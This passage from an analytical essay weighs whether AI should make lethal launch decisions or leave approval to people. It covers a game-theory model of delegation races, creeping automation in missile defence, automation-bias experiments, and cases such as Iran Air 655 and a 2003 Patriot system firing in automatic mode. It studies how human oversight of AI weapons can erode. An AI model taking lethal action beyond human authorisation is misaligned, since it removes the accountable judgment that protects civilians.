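At peak times, decisions would also come faster than the average. If 200 launchers appeared within one hour, a 30-minute review of each would take 100 desks. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. A single desk would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and a 30-minute review of each would take 500 desks. Spreading the decisions among many units would help, but that goal puts far more pressure on human approval than the average pace in Iran did.

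Unlike a defender, an attacker can usually slow down. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that militaries use these targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, yet almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A slower campaign might have done no better, but the war provides little evidence that taking a few more minutes per target would have prevented a US victory.

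### Too few trained people

Before AI, armed forces needed more staff to carry out more strikes. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. The best-known evidence that AI reduces the staff needed comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI decision-support system. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Drone units are also short of people. CSIS notes that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and that one small drone can need a crew of three to six, and argues that only software can solve the shortage.

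This is a good reason to automate analysis and piloting, but the launch decision takes only a small part of the labour. The 20 people in the exercises still chose targets, and Maven passed their requests up the chain of command for approval. If software replaced five of the six people behind a drone strike and left the commander, it would cut the crew by 83%. With 30-minute flights and two-minute decisions, that commander could handle up to 15 drones, provided they reached their targets at different times. A shortage of approvers could be a real problem if a swarm arrived all at once.

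Armed forces also want to keep their people out of danger. CSIS gives the example of an F-15E that went down over Iran in April 2026. The rescue of its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft. Remote control already takes the crew out of the aircraft while leaving the launch decision to a person. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego said that taking people out of the decision would make killing easier, and therefore make it easier to go to war.

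### Whether a machine would make fewer mistakes

Soldiers under fire may shoot out of fear or anger, and tired analysts may miss things. Software has neither problem, and an unmanned weapon can wait for better evidence because nobody aboard will die if it waits too long. But a remotely operated drone can also wait, and shorter shifts would reduce analysts' fatigue. Software acting alone should therefore be compared with rested people who work at a safe distance and have the same software to help them.

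One test made roughly that comparison. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the 18th Airborne Corps told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI alone achieved 44% precision in identifying objects, that people alone achieved about 85%, and that people exceeded 95% when AI showed them where to look. If precision means the share of identifications that were correct, AI alone would have fallen short of the launch threshold even if a wrongful strike did only as much harm as a rightful one did good.

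The test is some years old, so the 44% is a poor guide to current software. Software may well become so good at recognition that human help adds nothing. But the test measured only whether people and software could recognise objects, not whether they could judge if destroying a launcher was worth the risk to a school.

Software mistakes can also spread further. A frightened soldier may fire on one wrong vehicle, but a fault in a shared recognition model could make every drone using it attack the same kind of wrong vehicle. So even if the average error rate fell, the risk of many wrongful strikes in one night could rise. SecurityWeek reports that, in the dispute with Michael, Anthropic argued that even the best current models are too unreliable to run weapons without human control. More reliable models could remove that objection, but the question of who should decide how much civilian harm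 is acceptable would remain.

### The fear that an opponent will delegate first

The race argument is that a country must delegate the decision because its opponent will. CSIS compares the advantage of being first to build the software for autonomous warfare to the advantage of being first to build a nuclear weapon. Whether the argument works depends on what each side gains and risks.

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between keeping human approval and delegating. If only one delegates, it gains a military advantage g and the other suffers a loss l. Each country that delegates also imposes an expected harm k on both, from accidents and from crises that turn into unintended wars. If both delegate, their military advantages cancel out, but each bears an expected harm of 2k. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

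| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −l − k, g − k |
| A delegates | g − k, −l − k | −2k, −2k |

If B keeps human approval, A does better by delegating when g is greater than k. If B delegates, A does better by delegating when l is greater than k. When both conditions hold, delegating is A's best choice whatever B does.

For example, let g and l be 3 and k be 1. If B keeps approval, A gets 2 by delegating and 0 otherwise. If B delegates, A gets −2 by delegating and −4 otherwise. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get −2, although both would have got 0 by keeping approval. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

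Verification alone isn't enough, because A would gain by delegating even if it knew for certain that B was keeping approval. An agreement also needs a penalty. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability v, and a country caught cheating loses P, then cheating is no longer worthwhile once vP exceeds g − k, which is 2 here. With a penalty of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheats. The penalty could be that the other country delegates from then on.

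Now suppose that delegation is more dangerous and brings less advantage, with k at 2, g at 1 and l still at 3. Delegating against a restrained opponent yields −1, which is worse than 0, so neither country wants to go first. But against an opponent that has delegated, keeping approval yields −5 and delegating yields −4. With these numbers, a country should delegate only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Verification can work here without any penalty, because credible evidence of restraint removes the reason to delegate. If k were above 3, neither country would gain by delegating, whatever the other did.

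The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what supporters of the race argument would have to establish. The case for automating missile defence hardly depends on that argument, since an incoming missile leaves the same few seconds to respond whether or not the enemy has automated its own defences. For attacks on buildings, it is unclear why armed forces would have to match an enemy's faster launch decisions rather than improve their defences or add more people to approve strikes.

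Restraint would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but switching a system from human approval to human veto may require only a change to a software setting, which a country could make after the inspectors leave. Verification would be easier if the weapon's hardware prevented it from firing without a person's authorisation.

### What is known about China and Russia

Some US officers have little doubt that their opponents will delegate the decision to AI. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy commander of US Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement, but named no specific system. Some sources describe the SGR-A1, a sentry gun belonging to South Korea, a US ally, in similar terms.

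Public evidence on China is limited. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco refer to journalism and research on Chinese experiments with strategic and tactical decision-support systems. Such systems leave the launch decision to people, so the experiments don't show whether China has delegated that decision or intends to.

According to CSIS, Russia keeps improving its nearly autonomous V2U drone without the ethical and regulatory limits that bind Western countries. But CSIS also says that in a typical Russian drone strike, a commander decides whether to attack, as in Ukrainian strikes. Russia therefore seems to be trying out delegation in some weapons while people still decide on most drone strikes.

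Opponents also have to guess what the United States will do. A funding request for fiscal year 2027 would give roughly $54 billion to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the memo setting those deadlines came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. Neither step commits the United States to delegating launch decisions, but a Chinese planner could easily take them as a sign that it will, and argue for delegating in response.

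### Delegation by small steps

Plans for US missile defence show how armed forces could also delegate the launch decision without ever deciding to. The Army intends to start by defining what human operators do at each terminal, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). Defense One (2025) quotes a proponent of "smart fire control" who wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut a crew from a dozen to two. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, wants operators to be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He expects to move further towards automation as a fight speeds up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*.

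Suppose twelve operators handle 60 radar tracks an hour, which allows 12 minutes of operator time for each. Software takes over the sorting, and the force reassigns ten of the operators. The remaining two have two minutes per track, which is enough on an ordinary day. Then an attack produces 600 tracks in an hour, which leaves them 12 seconds for each. Until now an operator has had to approve each shot, but for that night the commander lets the system fire unless an operator vetoes it. The system performs well, and nobody restores the approval requirement. A year later, another unit adopts the same setting for ground targets because it has worked well.

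Each step is reasonable on its own, and nobody ever asks whether a machine should decide to attack people. Going back takes more than changing the setting, because two operators can't do the work of twelve. ARI adds that weapons programmes gain supporters, units come to depend on their equipment, and doctrine adapts to its capabilities. It therefore wants Congress to set requirements for human involvement before the systems enter service.

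A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". With an adjustable system, whether that is true depends on the setting in use. Armed forces could require a named commander to authorise each switch from requiring human approval to allowing only a human veto. Each authorisation would cover a stated type of target for a fixed number of hours, after which the system would return to requiring approval. Armed forces would also have to keep enough trained operators to handle those approvals.

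## Why launching is treated as a step beyond intelligence and targeting support

Few officers object to software that finds missile launchers in satellite images. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts, and he favours using AI to help select targets. Letting software launch a strike is far more contentious. The practical reasons are that the decision to launch is the last chance to catch a mistake and that nobody can undo a launch. The moral and legal reasons are that weighing civilian lives against military gain is a value judgment, that a person should answer for each killing, and that letting a calculation decide who dies offends human dignity.

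Some critics of this distinction argue that software has often determined whether to strike before a person approves the launch, while others argue that a commander has often decided this before the machine launches.

### Supporting the kill chain and controlling it

David Deptula draws this line in military terms, between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, points out that US forces have long used automation in weapons and targeting. He thinks software can do much of the work as long as people still make the judgments about using force.

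Deptula's standard, that commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", is looser than a rule that a person must approve every launch. Its wording is close to that of Directive 3000.09, which does not require human approval of each strike. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over an empty desert might meet the standard even though the drone makes the launch decision.

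Software that selects the evidence can largely determine the decision to launch, even if its official role is only to support that decision. Deptula's distinction identifies what to protect, but it does not by itself show that the launch is the place to protect it.

### The last chance to catch a mistake

Errors can enter at every step of the kill chain. An analyst may mistake a lorry for a launcher, or a database may contain an outdated entry for a building that is now a school. Before launch, anyone who notices the error can easily take the target off the list. After launch, the error can be corrected only if someone can still divert or disarm the weapon.

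*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. The planned action was a boarding, not a missile strike, and it is unclear how the error was discovered, so the case doesn't prove that people approving launches catch mistakes. It does show that a false report can get through most of the process, and that stopping an operation late is much better than not stopping it.

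This argument supports a check at launch, but software could also do the checking. A human check is most useful if people and software make different mistakes. Suppose recognition software wrongly labels ten lorries as launchers. A second copy of the same software, given the same images, will repeat all ten errors. A person who spots seven of them prevents seven wrongful strikes. But if that person sees only the software's summary, they may miss all ten. A different program using a different sensor might also catch as many errors as the person.

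### A decision nobody can undo

Holding fire usually leaves the choice open, while launching closes it. The simple launch rule described earlier ignores this. Take a benefit of 10 for hitting a real launcher, a harm of 90 for hitting the wrong vehicle, a 95% probability that the vehicle is a launcher, and no bystanders. Launching now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5

Now suppose that ten more minutes of watching would settle what the vehicle is, but there is a 30% chance that it escapes first. Waiting is worth

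0.7 × 0.95 × 10 = 6.65

So waiting is better, even though the 95% probability is already above the rule's 90% threshold. Launching at once is better only if the chance of escape is above about 47%.

Holding fire can also be irreversible, since the launcher may fire on a city during those ten minutes. Software can make this calculation as well as a person can. Because a launch can't be undone, whoever decides has good reason to be patient and seek better evidence, but this is a weak reason to insist that a human decide.

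Which step is irreversible also depends on the weapon. Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, compares autonomous weapons to landmines, which cannot tell friend from foe once in place and are hard to recall. Laying a mine is the irreversible step, and so is activating a drone that nobody can contact after take-off, even though the drone may not pick a target until hours later.

### A judgment of value

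*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) is one of the original statements of the moral case. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law of war implicitly requires human judgment, because the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity depend on it. He derives from this requirement and from human rights a duty not to authorize a machine to start using lethal force on its own.

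Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, developed the point about proportionality in a 2013 UN report. A target's value changes as the war goes on, and lawyers interpret the rule through ideas such as common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do. Heyns left open whether programmers could ever code those ideas.

That doubt is weaker now that a language model can read a legal manual and write a plausible assessment of a strike on the truck beside the school. But even a better model can't be tested against a correct answer, because none exists. Testers can count how often the software misidentifies a launcher, but they cannot measure how much risk to children destroying one would justify, and two reasonable commanders with the same facts may disagree. A model trained on past decisions could predict what most commanders would do, but somebody would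 still have to choose which commanders it should copy. So the argument is now less about whether a machine has the skill to make the trade-off than about who has the authority to make it.

Whoever has that authority can use it before launch. Heyns reported that some experts would have commanders assess proportionality and leave other parts of the decision to the machine. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, adds that an attack is legally assessed as a whole, not engagement by engagement. A commander could therefore decide in the morning how much risk to civilians destroying a launcher would justify. But circumstances change. Heyns argues that the duty to take precautions may require a last-minute change of plan, and a weapon activated hours earlier may leave no opportunity for one.

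### Someone to answer for each death

Heyns also argued that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and so "internalize (or assume responsibility for) the cost of each life lost". He told the Human Rights Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Heyns wanted somebody to face the choice beforehand, whereas the responsibility gap concerns whether anyone meets the conditions for blame afterwards.

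A machine cannot take responsibility for a launch decision. *Robots and Respect* (2016), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, distinguishes a minimal sense of autonomy, in which a weapon does something significant without direct human oversight, from the strongest sense, in which it is a moral agent responsible for its own actions. A weapon needs only minimal autonomy to decide to launch, but it would have to be a moral agent to be responsible for that decision.

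*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a soldier's account, shows both the appeal and the limits of the argument. Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. Ramos authorised the snipers and machine-gun team to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

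Ramos concludes that people must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The story is evidence against relying on people for accuracy, because a trained leader got it wrong even though several sources agreed, and Ramos concedes that software flagging contradictions might have helped. The story better supports the claim that a person who makes the decision can take responsibility for it and explain it.

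Even in ordinary warfare, gunners who shell a map reference rarely know who is there, and one order may kill fifty people. It is therefore more realistic to require that a person decide on each attack, knowing roughly what it will do, than that a person think about every victim individually. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing dehumanises those who carry it out as well as its targets, partly because authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. Routine could also wear down the restraint of a person who approves a hundred strikes in a shift.

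### Human dignity

Unlike the arguments so far, the dignity argument applies even to a machine that performs well enough. Heyns separates the question of whether machines can choose targets properly from the question of whether they should. If they should not, their accuracy is irrelevant, and the objection applies to attacks on enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

Asaro writes that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life", a position Kahn (2022) quotes and calls "Prohibitionism". Human Rights Watch adds that a machine cannot understand the value of a life because it is not alive, and that its algorithms "reduce people to data points". Stephen Goose, also of Human Rights Watch, wrote in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014) that such weapons would cross "a fundamental moral and ethical line". *Prohibiting Autonomous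 Weapons* puts dignity ahead of the many other arguments for a ban, such as the risks of arms races and failures spreading at machine speed.

Sharkey (2018) objects that other weapons also compromise dignity and that the concept is ambiguous, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. This is a good objection, since an artillery shell doesn't understand the value of a life either, and a soldier who kills out of hatred shows the victim no respect. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a person chose to fire the shell, but then their argument is that a person should decide, and dignity adds little to it.

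The argument is also harder to apply to war than to policing. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns calling the use of such machines in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", and notes that some governments later used this reasoning in talks on weapons. Police need a reason to shoot a particular person, normally an immediate threat to life. In war, as Heyns acknowledges, commanders may target people because they belong to the enemy's forces. The law of war already permits killing by category, so it is unclear how much worse it is for a machine to apply the category.

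Heyns would forbid full autonomy even if it clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives. Suppose a campaign with human approval kills twelve civilians and the same campaign with machine decisions kills eight. Following his rule would mean four more deaths, and people living near the targets might well prefer the machine. Heyns argued in the 2013 report that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law demands, while machines built to meet only the legal minimum cannot. The strength of this argument depends on how often soldiers are merciful, and engineers could also set a machine to hold fire more often than the law requires.

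None of this applies to shooting down an unmanned missile, because no person is the target.

### The machine may have decided already

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues that human approval can make an attack look more careful than it was. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (April 2026), Villar distinguishes human control, such as the power to approve or stop an attack, from human judgment, which means working out from the circumstances whether the attack is lawful. Someone can have the power to approve an attack without making that judgment.

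The problem, on this account, begins when software generates target profiles. The software filters a mass of data for features that it has itself identified as relevant, then presents the result as a target ready for attack. The person who approves the target doesn't see the context that gave the data its meaning, though that context can decide whether the target is lawful. For example, whether a civilian who has joined the fighting is a lawful target depends on what that person is doing now, and a resemblance to known fighters is not enough. The public then takes the approval as proof that somebody took due care, but Villar calls the resulting legitimacy "purely illusory". The criticism doesn't apply to tools that only display information and leave people to work out which targets are lawful.

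Villar explains convincingly how a signature can mislead the public, but goes too far in concluding that target profiles make due care unfeasible. A commander who receives the truck as a recommended target can open the live video, ask how old the information about the school is, and refuse to strike. Villar's argument is conceptual, and finding out whether commanders actually do this requires evidence. The argument resembles Davidovic's about AI agents and has the same limit, since a poor file weakens the final decision without making it meaningless.

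Others, including CSIS, would extend weapons rules to the software behind the launch. A definition from the UN talks, which Villar quotes, covers "an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", which could include a sensor network, a targeting program and a missile together. The broadest version of this idea treats the whole software kill chain as the weapon.

Drafters of the 2027 defence bill in the US House of Representatives wanted Directive 3000.09 to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including planning and target development. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". Clark is concerned because many specialists check one another in traditional planning,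 but it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, also wants oversight but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve.

Rules for planning software can work alongside a rule about launching. The planning rules could ensure that the file mentions the school, and the launch rule could ensure that a person considers that information before the missile leaves. Treating everything as one weapon would be a mistake, because a single rule would be too strict for a program that sorts satellite images or too lax for a mechanism that releases missiles.

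### The commander may have decided already

The opposite criticism is that nobody needs to approve each launch, because the commander who activates a weapon within tight limits has already made the decision. Heyns opposes full autonomy but accepts part of this view. He argues that an operator who sends a weapon to an area without civilians has made the decisions about distinction and proportionality by choosing the terrain, and exercises control from the "wider loop".

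*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier, after AI had identified the targets. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Whoever launched the swarm had, in a sense, decided to kill anyone in the area, much as a gunner does before a barrage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz instead sees the attack as killing without human intervention, which existing law fails to capture. Both descriptions are partly right, because a person chose the area and the software then selected which soldiers to attack within it.

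How far the decision to activate a drone still covers a later killing depends largely on how much time passes between them. Suppose an area is empty at activation and civilians enter it at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that nobody has entered after t hours is e^(−t/10), which is 99% after six minutes, 82% after two hours and 30% after twelve. A commander who activates a drone for six minutes therefore knows nearly everything that matters about who will be there, while one who activates it for twelve hours, as in the earlier valley example, is mostly guessing by the end.

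So the criticism holds for short missions in places the commander can see, and for targets that civilians don't resemble, but not for long missions in places where people live. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that autonomous weapons also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### What the public thinks of the line

The largest recent comparison of public attitudes suggests that many people see autonomous killing as a separate step, though most do not reject it outright. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region.

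Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each set had three levels of automation. The table gives the simple average of the nine countries' mean scores.

| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | 5.27 (analysing satellite images) | 5.15 (recommending evacuation routes) | 5.10 (steering drones that disrupt communications) |
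| Lethal | 5.05 (identifying targets for air strikes) | 4.92 (suggesting attacks during combat) | 4.51 (detecting and destroying enemy units) |

The score drops most when the software goes from suggesting attacks to carrying them out. Moving from a human in the loop to autonomy lowers the score by 0.42 points for lethal uses but by only 0.06 for non-lethal ones. Autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Its scores ranged from 3.89 in the United Kingdom, the only country below the scale's midpoint of 4, to 5.06 in Taiwan. In the United States, the score fell from 4.83 for suggested attacks to 4.31 for autonomous lethal force, about a quarter of the standard deviation in American answers.

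The same respondents were much stricter when asked about the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany, again out of 7. The contrast may be partly due to the survey's autonomous lethal example, which was a defence system destroying enemy units on a battlefield. An attack drone hunting people in a town would probably have scored lower. The lethal examples also differ in more than their level of automation, so the 0.42-point difference does not isolate the effect of removing the human.

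Principled opposition was almost unrelated to support for military AI in general. For the autonomous lethal system, people one standard deviation more opposed in principle gave scores 0.17 points lower, after the researchers controlled for other attitudes. People one standard deviation more convinced of AI's benefits gave scores 0.74 points higher.

Many respondents rated none of the six uses, most of them because they felt unable to judge. The share who chose "cannot assess" for every use ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger principled objections were more likely to be missing from the ratings, so the averages may overstate support. The survey shows that the distinction between launching a strike and providing intelligence or targeting support matches a common intuition, but not that the distinction is correct.

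### If human approval is weak

The argument that human approval matters because it is the last chance to stop a mistaken strike is much weaker if approvers accept almost everything the software recommends, as research on automation bias gives some reason to fear. If 40 of 2,000 proposed targets are wrong, an approver who catches half of the errors prevents 20 wrongful strikes, while one who catches a twentieth prevents two. A weak check could even do harm if analysts become less careful because they expect someone else to find their mistakes.

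The irreversibility of a strike still matters just as much, but rushed human approval does nothing to address it. More time, a second sensor or a weapon that can abort its attack would help more.

The claim that proportionality needs human judgment also holds up, but cursory approval doesn't provide that judgment. A commander who spends an hour setting limits for a short mission over an empty area exercises more judgment than someone who spends four seconds approving each strike.

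Approval by a person who has four seconds and a summary only partly meets the demand that somebody answer for each death. Investigators could still identify the approver, but punishing that person would come close to scapegoating. The approver also would not have faced the choice in the way that Heyns wanted.

The argument from dignity gives no reason to prefer cursory human approval to none. If nobody has really considered the AI system's recommendation, a calculation has determined who dies, even if a person pressed the button.

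A weak approval step may still be worth keeping because armed forces can strengthen it. They can show approvers the original video, give them more time or limit the number of strikes each person handles. If they abolish the step and reassign the staff, they will have to rebuild it before they can improve it. But keeping the step leads to improvement only if commanders treat poor checking as a fault to fix. If the approver's signature mainly reassures the public, as Villar fears, it may remove the pressure to improve the checks.

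## How well human approvers check a machine's recommendation

If a machine takes over the launch decision, armed forces lose the human approver's contribution, which may be small if the approver is rushed and sees only a summary. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

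### What a useful check needs

An approver needs enough time to examine the evidence, some of which must come from outside the system that made the recommendation. The approver also needs the skill to judge that evidence, which includes knowing how the software tends to fail. The approver must be free to refuse without being punished for the delay or having someone else approve the strike instead.

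A human approver stops a bad strike only if they have time to look, have a good enough independent picture of the situation, recognise the problem, and refuse. Suppose each condition is met 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones are met. The approver then stops only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of bad strikes. Extra time helps little if the approver spends it rereading the same outdated file.

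Civilian law also relies on human oversight, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines what the human needs for that oversight to be effective. Its examples are discouraging. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk-scoring tool but gradually returned to their old habits.

### Experiments with a military task

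Automation bias can mean acting on a machine's wrong advice or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An approver with this bias lets bad strikes through. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right, which leads the approver to block good strikes.

The largest experiment with a military task was run in 2022, before current AI. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to answer each. They then usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers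 decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants with a middling background in AI changed their answers most often after AI advice, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got them all right. These figures combine good and bad switches, so a lower rate doesn't by itself mean better judgment.

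Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

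Those percentages look low partly because the AI's advice was right in about half of the trials. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice in 8.3% of the trials where it was wrong, and civilians in 18.2%. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Military training may explain it, but so may the way the academy selects cadets, and the study can't separate the two.

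The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. The cadet total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Each cadet did five easy rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, close to the 516 the paper counts. The reported rates therefore probably don't mean that officers would refuse nearly half of all valid strikes, which would be a serious argument against human approval.

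Both experiments probably make human checking look better than it would be in a command post. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an approver usually sees the recommendation first. Advice that is wrong half the time also gives people good reason to be wary. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An approver who has seen 95 good recommendations in a row may be less alert to the next one than the cadets were.

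However, most people who approve planned strikes have more than seven seconds to decide, and an officer who might kill someone has more reason to concentrate than a cadet taking a survey for a few bonus points. The experiments also tested only one group of young future officers, and they measured only whether participants followed bad advice, not whether they missed a danger that the software failed to report.

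### What studies with newer AI add

Recent experiments have tested people working with real AI models, though on civilian tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence and human judgment was most needed. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people its two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it had got wrong. Giving people parts of the problem to solve, without showing them the AI's answer, did not produce this imbalance.

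*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from reviews of court cases that one side had not contested. People working alone did worse than the AI on every legal requirement, but people with AI help generally did better than either the AI or people alone. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. However, court reviewers have the case documents, which give them more independent evidence than many strike approvers get.

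*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. When teams started with the right answer, the AI misled them only 1.7% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, but when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct advice 64.5% of the time. This matters for strikes because an analyst's mistake may enter a database, come back as an AI recommendation and look to the approver like a second opinion.

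Having the software explain its recommendations does not reliably help approvers catch its mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

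In newer studies, the rate at which people catch AI mistakes depends heavily on the task and on what people see first. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most of the research is either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, so researchers know less about how people check AI in their ordinary work. The real military cases are less controlled than the experiments, but they show what happens when lives are at stake.

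### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane climbing along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The plane did not reply to radio warnings. About seven minutes after it took off, the captain ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board.

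The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's recorded data, which showed that the aircraft had climbed throughout. One operator had reported a military identification code, which the equipment had probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack the crew expected may have played a major role.

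The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning that the plane might be a threat. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small display and work out whether the plane was climbing or descending. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

Aegis recorded the right altitude and code for Flight 655, but people had to work out from them what the plane was. Kahn and colleagues, who treat the case as algorithm aversion, therefore go slightly too far when they write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner. The case is still the best example for the view that a machine might decide better than people under pressure. A program that held fire on any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have spared Flight 655, though an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it by imitating such an aircraft.

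### The Patriot losses, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification query, got no reply and fired, killing both crew members on the Tornado.

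The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so it could not easily get a wider picture from headquarters. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms.

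On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the unit ordered its launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired the missiles.

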